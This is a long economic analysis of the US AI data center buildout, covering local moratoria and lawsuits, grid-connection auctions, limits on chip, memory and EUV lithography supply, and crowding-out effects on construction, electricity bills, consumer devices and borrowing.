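Nearly 500 American towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or ban on data centers by early October 2026, according to ABC 10 News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). That is a little over 1% of local governments, but they are spread widely. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton, *Coming to a county near you*, 2026). California cities and counties have passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans since June (Ortiz, *California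 cities pull the plug on data centers*, 2026). New York has a statewide moratorium on very large data centers, the first in the country.

Voters also favored tighter controls in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures decided by November 4 (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Edmond, Oklahoma, then extended its moratorium until the end of June 2027, and Boise, Idaho, banned new "mega data centers" although nobody had applied to build one.

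Moratoria are likely to delay only a small share of the data center capacity planned in the areas they cover. SemiAnalysis checked each project in those areas and found that only three, with about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned, were likely to be late. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that most moratoria don't affect a project's site, permits or schedule. For instance, a developer may already have its permits, or the pause may end before construction was due to start. The three projects equal about 6% of the 38 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects to open in the United States in 2027.

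The audit has two important gaps. It leaves out a pause by the Texas environmental agency, which issues air permits in one of the country's fastest-growing data center markets. It also counts only planned projects, so it misses any that developers never proposed because of the local rules.

Air permits matter most to sites that generate their own power. xAI's first data center in Memphis could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid when it opened in 2024, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines, as Works in Progress describes. It ran many of them without a permit, arguing that they were temporary, while residents and environmental groups objected to the pollution. The county health department approved 15 turbines in July 2025. Generating its own power saved xAI a long wait for the grid, but the dispute continued. In October 2026 the Memphis city council voted 7 to 5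 for a 135-day moratorium on data centers, after an 18-month version failed in a tie.

### What courts have done

Either side can sue, and lawsuits have both rescued projects and stopped them. A small local government can rarely afford a long case against a company with billions at stake. In 2025, Saline Township in Michigan refused to rezone farmland for a data center. The developer, Related Digital, sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The township settled within weeks and allowed the project, which became a Stargate site of more than a gigawatt for OpenAI and Oracle.

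Money helped less in Prince William County, Virginia, where two developers planned one of the world's largest groups of data centers on about 2,000 acres. The county approved the rezoning, but residents sued, and in August 2025 a judge voided the approval because the county had not given proper public notice. The developers appealed. The county is now moving to stop allowing data centers to be built without case-by-case approval, according to the newsletter *Data Centers: Weekly Briefing* (Urbano, 2026).

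Lawsuits are a poor way to gain time, even for a company that wins. In the Carnegie model, delaying a one-gigawatt site costs its owner $450 million a month, so a one-year case would cost $5.4 billion if nothing else were holding up the project.

### Moving and paying residents

A developer whose project meets resistance can look for another site. Tilton (2026), in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, reports that most bans are in metropolitan areas, while two-thirds of new facilities are going to rural areas. Land is only about 3% of the cost of building, so abandoning a site early is cheap. It becomes much more expensive once the developer has a place in a grid queue, because the connection is tied to the site.

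Developers who avoid one approval by building abroad often need another. Wu and colleagues note that a grid connection can take up to ten years in established European data center hubs. The Gulf states have offered land and power quickly, and OpenAI and its partners are building a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. But exporting advanced chips there requires US government approval.

Developers can also offer residents a share of the gains. Related Digital's settlement with Saline Township included about $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and other local purposes, which is less than 0.05% of the cost of building a gigawatt of capacity. Paying $10,000 to each of 10,000 households would cost $100 million, about as much as a week of delay in the Carnegie model. Developers can afford to pay residents far more than they have, and doing so might reduce opposition if residents mainly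 object to bearing the burdens while others profit.

Some objections are harder to settle with money. In the cities that Greenwood describes, the concerns are noise, water, emissions and pressure on the electricity supply. A developer can pay for quieter fans or a cooling system that uses little water, but a resident who doesn't want the building there at all may see a larger offer as a bribe. A council also can't legally sell its vote, so payments have to go through public agreements, which opponents can challenge. Saline Township accepted its money only after a lawsuit, so the case is weak evidence of what residents would have agreed to freely.

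### The proposal to auction connections

Works in Progress proposes letting developers bid for faster grid studies. Each year, the grid operator would admit the highest bidders to a few small groups that it studies quickly. Everyone else would stay in the regular annual group. Several grid operators already have fast tracks, but they choose projects by official criteria such as readiness. Bids could work better because developers know things that officials don't, such as whether the neighbors are likely to fight the project. Speculators would drop out if they had to pay.

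An auction would also give the grid operator some of the scarcity rent that now goes to holders of existing connections. The operator could use this money to build lines or reduce other customers' charges.

Smaller users have good reason to object. In the Carnegie model, a 100-megawatt data center loses $543 million by opening a year late, so its owner could bid up to $5.4 million per megawatt to avoid the delay. A factory that uses 20 megawatts and earns $20 million a year could bid at most $1 million per megawatt. AI companies would win nearly every place, and the largest of them would outbid the rest. The factory could still use the regular queue, but the fast-track projects could take up the engineers' time and the last spare capacity on the lines. Reserving some capacity for small users would reduce this problem, but the old queue would still allocate that capacity.

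Rich companies might also buy connections to keep them from rivals, unless they had to give up any they didn't use. A utility that kept the proceeds would earn more when connections were scarce, so regulators would have to direct the money elsewhere.

The main limitation of an auction is that it speeds up the study but not construction. If PJM can finish its studies in a year, a winning bidder saves months at most and may still wait years for a line. Auctions would help most where the grid has spare capacity but speculative requests are delaying other projects, and would mainly determine which projects wait where there is no spare capacity.

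### Whether refusals grow with the buildout

Higher prices usually make a scarce input easier to get over time, because suppliers produce more. Local consent could instead become harder to get as spending rises, because each additional data center affects more neighbors and puts more pressure on electricity supplies.

Resistance has grown quickly. In February 2026, Axios reported that state legislatures had seen more than ten moratorium proposals in a month and that Sightline knew of only nine canceled projects. Eight months later, nearly 500 communities had acted. Data Center Watch (2026) observes in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that governments increasingly restrict data centers before anyone has proposed one. Such rules delay no current projects, which partly explains the small number in SemiAnalysis's audit, but they leave developers fewer places to build next.

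SemiAnalysis expects annual capacity additions in the United States to rise from 21 gigawatts in 2026 to 84 in 2030. By a rough calculation, if moratoria continued to delay 6% of each year's capacity, 5 of those 84 gigawatts would be late. If the delayed share grew in proportion to the amount of construction, it would reach about 13%, or 11 gigawatts. Even then, additions in 2030 would be more than three times those in 2026. Refusals would have to block three-quarters of the capacity planned for 2030 to keep additions at the 2026 level.

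City and county bans are unlikely to limit the buildout while developers can build in another county. Statewide bans are a greater threat because a few large states hold so much of the planned capacity. A long halt in Texas would matter more than hundreds of small moratoria. In August, Aton reported that governors and state lawmakers were hesitant to follow New York.

Spending more could make local consent harder to get, because the easiest way to avoid the grid queue is to burn gas near people's homes. SemiAnalysis expects on-site power to supply well over half of new American data centers from 2028. Each of those sites needs an air permit and neighbors who will tolerate it. In Memphis, xAI used turbines to avoid the queue, which gave residents another reason to object.

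## Processors and memory

Computing hardware makes up well over half of a data center's cost, so a rise in hardware prices shrinks the buildout far more than the same percentage rise in the price of labor or transformers. Buyers often can't get as much hardware as they can pay for, because a chip factory takes longer to build than a data center.

### How the chips depend on each other

An AI processor such as Nvidia's Rubin comes in one package with stacks of memory chips beside it. The stacks, called high-bandwidth memory or HBM, consist of DRAM, the working memory of nearly all computers. The processor constantly fetches data from the stacks and sits idle if the data arrives late.

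Manufacturers make both kinds of chip on wafers, thin discs of silicon. A lithography machine prints each layer of the circuit by shining light through a stencil called a mask. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines in volume. Patel calculates that one gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometer process, 6,000 from its older 5-nanometer process and 170,000 wafers of DRAM.

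HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, so each gigabyte made for an AI chip displaces three or four gigabytes for other computers. Ordinary DRAM is a poor substitute because a processor using it would spend most of its time waiting for data. One HBM stack delivers about 2.5 terabytes per second, while ordinary DRAM along the same stretch of the processor's edge delivers at most 0.13.

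A chip factory takes two to three years to build. To keep the air clean enough, its ventilation has to replace all of it every three seconds. ASML ships each EUV machine in pieces on several planes, and reassembling and testing it takes many months. Companies can't quickly convert a processor factory to make memory. The memory makers lost money in 2023, stopped building factories, and resumed only some months after prices had risen. Patel therefore expects little new factory space for memory before late 2027 or 2028. Micron, an American memory maker, saved time by buying an existing factory in Taiwan.

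### The rise in memory prices

Large customers buy memory at contract prices, which they usually renegotiate every quarter. Patel put the price of DRAM at about $12 a gigabyte by March 2026, compared with $3 to $4 a year earlier. Contract prices then kept climbing, according to figures and forecasts from the market research firm TrendForce.

| Quarter of 2026 | Rise in DRAM contract prices over the quarter before |
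|---|---|
| First | about 95% |
| Second | about 80% |
| Third | about 40% |
| Fourth | 10–20% |

The first figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion* and the next two from Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). Together, the four increases would leave DRAM at five to six times its price at the end of 2025. This estimate is approximate because the figures may not all cover the same products.

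Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) forecasts that fourth-quarter prices will rise 10% to 15% for ordinary DRAM and 15% to 20% for NAND, the chips that store data when the power is off. Eastmoney's later report puts the DRAM increase at about 20%. Either DRAM figure would be the smallest rise of the year, but supply has not caught up with demand. 蘇 (2026) reports in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that PC makers are still buying aggressively because they expect DRAM to stay scarce in 2027. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading manufacturers to fall by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. Manufacturers are not closing DRAM factories on that scale, so this forecast probably refers to deliveries to customers outside the server market.

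TrendForce expects quarterly DRAM price increases to shrink to between zero and 5% by the second half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). TrendForce's four forecasts for 2027 add up to a further rise of 8% to 31%. Another research firm, Counterpoint, expects prices to stabilize around the middle of the year.

### Spending in dollars and in hardware

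In April 2026 Microsoft planned to spend $190 billion for the year, and its chief financial officer attributed $25 billion of that to higher prices for memory and other components. The same equipment would have cost $165 billion at the old prices, so the increases added 15%. (By October the plan was $170 billion.) Meta raised the top of its range by $10 billion, to $145 billion, and mainly blamed component prices, "particularly memory". Microsoft also warned that it would remain short of processors and storage through at least the end of 2026 despite the extra spending.

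*Big Tech capex growth may be far slower than it looks*, Briefly's summary of a Business Insider article, reports that analysts at RBC Capital Markets expected the largest cloud companies' combined spending on memory to rise from $107 billion in 2025 to $237 billion in 2026. That $130 billion increase would be about 45% of the growth in their capital spending. The analysts attributed roughly $98 billion of the memory increase, or three quarters, to higher prices alone.

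The other $32 billion buys more memory. At 2025 prices, the companies' memory purchases would cost $139 billion, 30% more than the year before. The companies would pay about 70% more per unit than in 2025.

Subtracting the price effect from total spending gives a rough measure of real growth, but the result depends on the starting figure. RBC's 45% implies that spending grew by about $289 billion from a 2025 base of $311 billion, while Tom's Hardware puts 2025 spending at $410 billion. RBC may have counted only spending on cloud data centers, or used a different group of companies. RBC also made its estimate when planned spending for 2026 totaled almost $600 billion, compared with about $730 billion in October.

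| Figures used | 2025 | 2026 | Growth in dollars | Growth without the rise in memory prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBC's implied base | $311 billion | $600 billion | 93% | 61% |
| Reported 2025 spending, early 2026 plans | $410 billion | $600 billion | 46% | 22% |
| Reported 2025 spending, October plans | $410 billion | $730 billion | 78% | 54% |
| The same, with a larger share for memory | $410 billion | $730 billion | 78% | 28% |

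The last row allows for the price increases since RBC's estimate. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that memory would take 47% of the major cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, or $343 billion of $730 billion. If the companies still buy 30% more memory than in 2025, about $204 billion of their spending is due to higher prices.

Real growth in 2026 is therefore probably between 28% and 54%, well below the 78% growth in dollar spending. This range measures growth in purchases rather than in gigawatts. Some of the money pays for sites that will open later, and other components have also become more expensive. Each year's purchases add to existing capacity, so total capacity would keep growing even if purchases stayed flat.

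Higher memory prices have already shrunk the buildout more than doubling every construction worker's pay would. Memory made up about 26% of the companies' 2025 spending, based on RBC's figure for memory and the reported total. A 70% price rise therefore adds 18% to their costs, so a fixed budget buys 15% less. Doubling construction pay would add about 5% to costs.

TrendForce also expects the cloud companies' capital spending to rise another 50% in 2027 and memory's share to reach 68%. Spending on everything else would then fall by about 9%. That is hard to reconcile with the companies' plans to keep adding capacity, which requires processors and buildings as well as memory. TrendForce may have overestimated memory's share, or the companies may have to spend more than it expects.

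### Patel's limit of 200 gigawatts a year

Patel expects lithography machines to become the main limit on AI compute by 2028 or 2029. His calculation starts with the number of times an EUV machine has to expose a wafer:

1. A 3-nanometer wafer needs about 20 EUV exposures, so the 55,000 wafers in a gigawatt of Rubin chips need 1.1 million. The other processor wafers and the memory bring the total to about 2 million.
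2. One machine exposes roughly 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which comes to about 590,000 exposures a year.
3. A gigawatt of chips each year therefore takes about 3.5 machines.
4. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 machines. Patel expects ASML to make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030, for a total of around 700.
5. If all 700 worked on AI chips, they could supply 200 gigawatts a year.

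ASML now plans to expand faster than Patel assumed in March. ASML (2026) reported in July that it could make around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, would add 30% to that capacity for 2027, and was studying another 30% increase for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* converts this to 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, so ASML would reach Patel's 2030 rate two years early. The next table adds these machines to the existing ones and assumes that production stays at 110 a year after 2028.

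| End of year | EUV machines made that year | Machines in use | Gigawatts a year if all make AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 315–365 | 90–104 |
| 2027 | 85 | 400–450 | 114–129 |
| 2028 | 110 | 510–560 | 146–160 |
| 2030 | 110 | 730–780 | 209–223 |

The faster expansion raises Patel's limit by only about 10%, because most of the machines in use in 2030 would have been installed anyway. If ASML kept adding 30% a year after 2028, the limit would be around 250 gigawatts. Machines delivered late in a year contribute little until the following year, so actual output would be somewhat lower.

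ASML may do a little better. In October its chief executive said planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand and the company was looking for ways to expand further, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). So far it has avoided waiting for new buildings. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that it is cutting the time to build and test a machine from 22 weeks to 15 or 16. But its suppliers also have to keep up. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors that focus the light, about 18 for each machine, and Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people there do this work.

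Upgrades to existing machines could matter as much as new ones, but Patel leaves them out to keep his calculation simple. With 560 machines in use, a 10% increase in speed is equivalent to 56 extra machines, almost as many as ASML makes in 2026. ASML is also introducing a more precise machine called high-NA, and chipmakers have agreed to develop larger masks for it. Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML's $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026) reports that the larger masks could raise chip production on the new machines by 40%, though chipmakers will adopt them only over several years.

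The figure of 3.5 machines also depends on how much power each chip draws. Patel says AI chips use about one watt per square millimeter and that doubling this might make them 20% faster. Chips from the same number of wafers would then fill twice as many gigawatts of data centers but do only 20% more computation, so gigawatts are a poor measure of how much compute gets built when chips are the limit.

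Lithography could support very rapid growth in AI computing until 2030, provided makers of phones and other computers accept a smaller share of EUV machines. SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 84 gigawatts in 2030. If the country still has 70% of AI data centers, as Patel estimates it does now, the world would add about 120 gigawatts. Making the chips for that would occupy about 420 EUV machines, or more than half of those in use, compared with about a third in 2026.

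### Why ASML and TSMC don't charge more

An EUV machine costs $300 million to $400 million. Making the chips for one gigawatt of data center capacity a year takes 3.5 machines, which together cost about $1.2 billion, while each gigawatt costs $50 billion. Spread over ten years of production, the machines make up about 0.2% of that cost, so ASML, the only company that makes them, could charge ten times as much and add only about 2% to the cost of AI compute. ASML is in the same position as the plasterers in Alfred Marshall's example, who could demand much higher wages because their work was essential but a small part of the cost of a house.

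ASML has never raised prices by more than its machines improved, according to Patel. MBI Deep Dives' *ASML 2Q'26* quotes the company's management as saying in the spring that its pricing "is not based on the squeeze" its customers are in. ASML sells to a few companies that it will depend on for decades. It needs them to adopt each new generation of machines and build factories around it, as TSMC is doing with high-NA. A customer that feels cheated during a shortage might delay its next order or help a competitor develop an alternative.

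This restraint is weakening. In July ASML's finance chief said the company had "better pricing power" and was discussing prices with customers, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML raises tool prices on soaring chip ASPs*. TSMC, its largest customer, reportedly resisted. Reuters' *ASML has room to raise prices, CFO says* reports that ASML's EUV capacity was already almost fully booked through 2027. Any price increase will therefore add little supply before 2028. ASML now also requires large deposits and has paused new orders for 2029 and 2030, according to TradingView's *Key facts*, an automated summary of Reuters reports.

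TSMC has similar reasons for caution. It has to pay for factories that will operate long after the current boom, so it favors customers with steady demand. Patel says TSMC is happier to make Amazon's general-purpose processors than Amazon's AI chips, although demand for AI chips is growing faster. High prices could also push customers toward Samsung or Intel. Apple is already talking to other manufacturers because AI chips are taking up some of its production capacity at TSMC.

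Committing early to buy chips matters more than offering a high price. Nvidia placed non-cancellable orders well before Google and Amazon saw how much they would need. When Google asked for more capacity in late 2025, TSMC could offer only about 5% to 10% more for 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia also booked over half of TSMC's 2026 capacity for the packaging that joins processors to memory. A company that ordered too late can still rent chips from one that ordered earlier, but renting only reallocates the existing supply.

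Memory makers, by contrast, charge close to the most buyers will pay, perhaps because buyers can switch suppliers more easily and past price wars have left buyers and suppliers with little loyalty to each other. But some large customers have long-term contracts that keep prices within a set range. 蘇 reports that these contracts have held some server memory prices below the market average.

### Which of these are hard limits before 2030

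The supply of advanced processors is a hard limit on the buildout through 2027. TSMC's output is growing, but however much a company pays, it can get more chips than TSMC has promised it only if another buyer gets fewer. Patel thinks there is little capacity left to move from phones and PCs to AI processors. New factories can ease the limit from about 2028, if ASML can equip them.

Scarce memory raises the cost of the buildout more than it limits its size. The cloud companies get more memory each year by outbidding makers of phones and computers, while total supply can grow only slowly until the new factories open. How long they can keep increasing their share depends on how much they already take, and estimates conflict. Tom's Hardware puts data centers' share of the world's memory output at 70%, while Patel said in March that consumer devices still used more than half.

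The larger data centers' share of the memory supply, the less extra memory they gain when prices rise. Suppose factories can't make any more memory, and other users buy 0.5% less for each 1% rise in price. A 10% price increase would then free up 7.5% more memory for data centers if they already use 40% of the supply, but only about 2% more if they use 70%. At the higher share, memory would become a hard limit in practice by 2027, because each further increase in data centers' supply would require a very large rise in an already high price.

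Shortages of some very cheap chips have also held up construction. TrendForce cut its forecast for growth in server shipments in 2026 from 20% to 13%, according to Tom's Hardware, because chips that manage a server's power and monitor its parts were taking 35 to 40 weeks to arrive. A finished server design can't do without these chips, and server makers would pay several times the normal price for them. The shortage should last months rather than years, since less advanced factories can make the chips and engineers can design servers around other models.

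### Getting more from each wafer

Patel says Nvidia triples or quadruples the performance of its processors every two years while raising their price by 50% to 100%. A dollar therefore buys 1.5 to 2.7 times as much performance after two years, unless shortages push prices up further. Performance per wafer grows less than performance per processor, because some of the improvement comes from using more silicon in each processor. Nvidia's Blackwell package joins two large chips, and Rubin Ultra will join four.

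Better connections between chips save more silicon. When running the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi at 100 tokens a second, Blackwell performs about 20 times as well as the earlier Hopper generation, although TSMC makes both with similar technology. Much of the gain comes from Nvidia's networking and from better use of the whole rack. Communication between chips is also the main reason Patel doubts that older factories could fill the gap. They could make new AI chips on the 7-nanometer process, but a model would have to run across more chips and would lose time whenever data moved between them.

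AI companies could also serve more customers with the same chips by running models more slowly. Patel estimates that Anthropic could cut the price of one of its models by a factor of four or five if users accepted half the speed, because each chip would handle many more requests at once. Anthropic was not offering this in March because customers preferred to pay for speed, but it remains an option if the shortage becomes severe enough.

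Improvements in software and chip design can thus make AI output grow much faster than the supply of wafers, even when that supply is a hard limit. But they don't necessarily end the shortage, because newer models also do more valuable work on the same chip. This is why Patel considers an H100 worth more in 2026 than when it was new, and why AI companies keep trying to buy more chips than TSMC can make.

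## What the buildout takes from the rest of the economy

AI companies get many of their scarce inputs by outbidding other buyers. The buildout can then keep growing, but the other buyers have to pay more or go without, which economists call crowding out.

Corden and Neary built the standard model of such a boom in *Booming Sector and De-Industrialisation in a Small Open Economy* (1982) to explain why an oil or gas boom often hurts a country's factories. Their model economy has three sectors. The booming sector and manufacturing sell at world prices, which they can't influence. Services sell only at home, at a price set by domestic supply and demand.

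The booming sector offers higher pay and draws workers out of both manufacturing and services. Corden and Neary call this the resource movement effect. The boom also raises incomes, and people spend part of the extra money on services. Service firms can then charge more and hire workers away from manufacturing, which is the spending effect. Factories lose workers in both ways and can't raise their prices, so their output and profits fall. Services may grow or shrink. Real wages may also rise or fall, because workers earn more but pay more for services.

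The AI buildout has so far worked mainly through the resource movement effect, since it uses large amounts of labor, equipment and power before it earns much. An exporter near a large site has to match data center pay but can't charge foreign customers more, while a local restaurant can pass on at least some of the cost. The model fits less well in other respects, because AI companies are big enough to move world prices, as they have with memory, and workers abroad make much of the equipment.

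In the model, a boom always raises potential national welfare, meaning that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. This result assumes that prices reflect true costs, which they often don't for data centers. Georgia, for example, exempts data centers from sales tax, and households can end up paying, through their electricity rates, for lines that a data center needs. The result also fails if AI companies greatly overestimate what their computers will earn, because other users could then have put the same workers and materials to better use.

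### Transfers and real losses

When the price of an input rises, other buyers pay more for what they still buy, and they buy less of it. Suppose they buy 100 hours of electrical work at $50 an hour, and the buildout raises the price by 10%. With an elasticity of demand of 0.5, they now buy 95 hours, and they pay $475 more for those hours than they would have at the old price. That $475 is a transfer, because electricians gain exactly what the buyers lose.

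The other five hours go to data centers, so some wiring elsewhere doesn't get done. This is a small but real loss to the original customers, who valued each of those hours at between $50 and $55 and save the $50 they would have paid. Their net loss on the five hours is about $12.50, so the transfer is 38 times as large.

Real losses are larger when scarce inputs are rationed by waiting rather than by price. A factory that waits three years behind data centers for a grid connection loses three years of production, however valuable, and no electrician or turbine maker receives a higher price in return.

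Transfers can also do harm. Poorer households spend a larger share of their income on electricity, so a higher price hurts them more than it helps a power company's shareholders. When the money goes abroad, the country as a whole loses it.

### Construction

Total US construction spending shrank while spending on data centers nearly doubled. The table shows the latest annualized figures from EconoTimes' *U.S. Data-Center Construction Spending Reaches Record Annualized $105.2 Billion* (2026) and the Census Bureau.

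| Type of construction | A year earlier | Latest month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers (October 2026) | $54 billion | $105 billion | +94% |
| All construction (September 2026) | $2,246 billion | $2,186 billion | −2.7% |

Spending on data centers overtook spending on offices in April 2025 (Peck, 2026, *Data center boom stays red-hot*). Excluding data centers and power plants, nonresidential construction spending in July 2026 was the lowest since September 2023 (Contractor, 2026, *Data Centers Drive July Growth in US Nonresidential Construction Spending*). Ken Simonson, chief economist of the contractors' association AGC, says other projects are "being held back" (Obando, 2026, *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing*).

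These figures don't show that data centers caused the decline in other private construction. That construction fell by about $88 billion over the year to August, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Data Center Construction Rises 73.2% as Other Private Construction Falls* (2026). Data center construction rose by $51 billion over the year to October. Even if every dollar of that increase had displaced a dollar of other construction, it would explain little more than half of the decline.

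The true share is probably smaller, because some of the workers and materials are new supply. With the illustrative elasticities used earlier (0.3 for supply and 0.5 for other buyers), about 60% of what data centers gain comes from other users, or roughly $32 billion, a little over a third of the decline.

Other construction has also slowed for reasons unrelated to data centers. The pandemic upended the office market and trade tensions shook the warehouse sector, according to Hansen (2026), *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms*. Around El Paso, data center construction has made employers compete for workers and raised wages, but tariffs and trade uncertainty had already stalled other investment, according to Bloomberg's *Fed's Logan Finds More Inflation Drivers in West Texas* (2026). In such cases, data centers employ people who might otherwise have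 had less work.

In AGC's 2026 survey, about 58% of firms said that data centers had increased competition for workers, and nearly half felt pressure to raise wages. The survey doesn't measure how many homes or factories were started late as a result, and no other study seems to either.

The effect on the price of a house is probably small. If electrical work is 5% of the cost of building one and becomes 20% more expensive, the house costs 1% more to build. A builder who can't find an electrician for two months has a bigger problem, because the nearly finished house stands empty while the construction loan accrues interest.

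### Wholesale electricity prices

*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimates that data centers raised American wholesale electricity prices by 2% to 6% between 2021 and 2025. This widely cited estimate is from the paper's March 2026 version.

The model ranks the country's coal, gas and oil plants by running cost. For each hour and region, it finds the cheapest combination of plants that meets demand, first with data centers and then without them. The most expensive plant in use sets the price. The result is a range because no data center publishes its hourly power use, and about a third don't report their capacity.

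In October Kay and colleagues raised the estimate to 6.9% nationally by 2025 and 15% in northern Virginia. The new version models 23 regional markets that trade electricity over lines of limited capacity, so data centers also raise prices in regions that have few of them. They lowered the forecast for 2028 to 12.3%, compared with 20% for a moderate buildout and 50% for a large one in the March version.

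About half of the increase in payments to generators is a transfer to plants that would have run anyway. Much of the other half pays the real costs of fueling and running the extra generation.

The March version holds the supply of power plants fixed, which probably makes the effect of data centers on electricity prices look too large. Without data centers, power companies would have built fewer plants and closed more old ones, so prices would have been higher than the model's prices for that case. The estimate is most reliable for periods too short to build a plant.

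Electricity prices can rise more near a data center because local power lines become congested. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *Don't Blame the Data Centers* cites a University of Southern California study that found the first data center at a point on the grid added $2.30 per megawatt-hour (less than a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour) to the local cost of congestion in its first year.

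ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* argues that market rules, rather than data center demand, explain why electricity prices rose much more in some regions than in others. Similar growth in data centers has not produced similar price increases everywhere, as it would if demand were the cause. In regions such as PJM, where capacity fees depend on demand forecasts, bills can rise before anyone has built the data centers. In other regions, such as Texas, generators earn money only for the electricity they deliver.

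ITIF is right that rules affect when customers pay and how much. But similar growth could have different effects even under identical rules, because one region may have spare power plants and another may not. Costs can also rise without capacity fees. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modeled Texas, which has no such fees, and found that a large enough buildout would raise household costs there, mainly through the wholesale price.

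### Household bills

A household's electricity bill covers the wholesale price of power and the cost of the grid. Data centers can raise the wholesale price, but they can also lower each household's share of the grid cost by helping to pay the fixed cost of existing lines and substations.

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, conclude that sharing the fixed costs mattered more until recently. They estimate that data centers lowered the average household's electricity rate by about 6% between 2019 and 2024. Simply comparing states would be misleading because developers may choose places where they expect power to stay cheap, so the researchers use the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947. Those plans affect where data centers went, and the researchers argue that they don't otherwise affect electricity prices after accounting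 for population and GDP.

That argument is open to question. States with a lot of highway for their population tend to have a lot of open land, which may also have made it cheaper to add wind and solar power. The highway plans are also a fairly weak predictor of where data centers were built. Two of the three authors work for EPRI, a research institute that electric utilities fund. Still, the result fits the raw figures. In Virginia, where data centers use over 20% of the electricity, rates rose about as much as the national average.

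A short calculation shows when data centers lower bills. In 2025 they used about 4.8% of American electricity, so fixed costs per kilowatt-hour were 4.8% lower than if other customers had paid them alone. Wholesale prices were 6.9% higher. If *f* is the share of the bill that goes to fixed costs, bills fall when

4.8 × *f* > 6.9 × (1 − *f*)

which requires *f* to be above 59%. The real threshold is higher, because large users usually pay less per kilowatt-hour than households and utilities have to build new lines for them. An April version of the Dallas Fed paper likewise found that new demand lowers bills only if fixed costs make up a very high share of them (Kay and colleagues).

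Watten and colleagues warn that supply limits could reverse their result, and the reversal may have begun. Residential electricity prices rose 27% between 2021 and 2025, mostly in line with general inflation (USAFacts, *Are AI data centers driving up your electric bill?*). But in 2025, average retail electricity prices rose 2.5% faster than inflation (Storrow, 2026, *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate*).

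The clearest increases are in the PJM region. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) finds no consistent link across states between growing electricity use and rising rates, but it attributes about half of the increase in PJM's capacity costs to growth in demand, mainly from data centers. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for the study, according to Energy Central. Crosier and colleagues report that PJM's independent market monitor attributes 40% of the cost of the December 2025 auction to data centers. That is about $6.6 billion of the $16.4 billion total, for one year.

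Household electricity prices in Texas could rise noticeably by 2030. Zhou and colleagues calculated where the grid would need new plants and lines to serve 371 announced projects with a total demand of 38.9 gigawatts. In the main case, households would pay 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May to October, or about $16 a month for 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase and new transmission lines for 32%. With the weather of other recent years, the increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents.

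Many of those projects will never open, but that spares households only part of the increase. If only a quarter of the announced demand appears, the wholesale part of the increase is still 0.67 cents, compared with 1.12 cents if all of the demand appears. Where developers put the power plants matters more. If they can build gas plants next to the data centers, the total increase drops to 0.92 cents.

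The effect on the national cost of living is small. Kay, Kilian and Taylor (2026), in *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation*, expect data centers to add 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points to annual inflation in 2030 through electricity prices. Rogelberg (2026), in *Middle-class Americans are paying for the data center and AI boom*, reports that Goldman Sachs also warns of higher food costs.

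### Phones and computers

AI companies have outbid consumers most visibly for memory. The rise in DRAM prices over the year to March 2026 added about $100 to the cost of a phone with 12 gigabytes of memory and around $135 to the cost of a laptop with 16. DRAM prices have more than doubled again since then.

A manufacturer can respond to higher memory prices by charging more, accepting a lower profit or installing less memory. Customers are worse off if they get less memory or keep an old phone for another year. If data centers' share of a fixed supply of memory rises from 50% to 60%, everyone else gets a fifth less.

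The effect is clearest in official statistics on the prices businesses charge one another. In *AI Imprint on Prices and Inflation*, written for the Richmond Fed, O'Trakoun (2026) points to producer prices for semiconductors and computers, because businesses do most of the investing in AI. These prices don't measure how many people went without a new phone, and tariffs or exchange rates may also have moved them.

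Much of the extra money American buyers pay for memory goes abroad, because two of the three largest memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean. For the world as a whole, the higher prices are still a transfer from buyers to memory makers.

### Interest rates

AI companies also compete with other borrowers. The Information expected about $300 billion of AI debt in 2026 and described two ways it could make other loans more expensive. Lenders may demand higher rates to absorb so much new debt, which would hurt companies with weaker credit the most. They may also sell government bonds to buy the debt of large technology companies, which would raise the rates everyone else pays.

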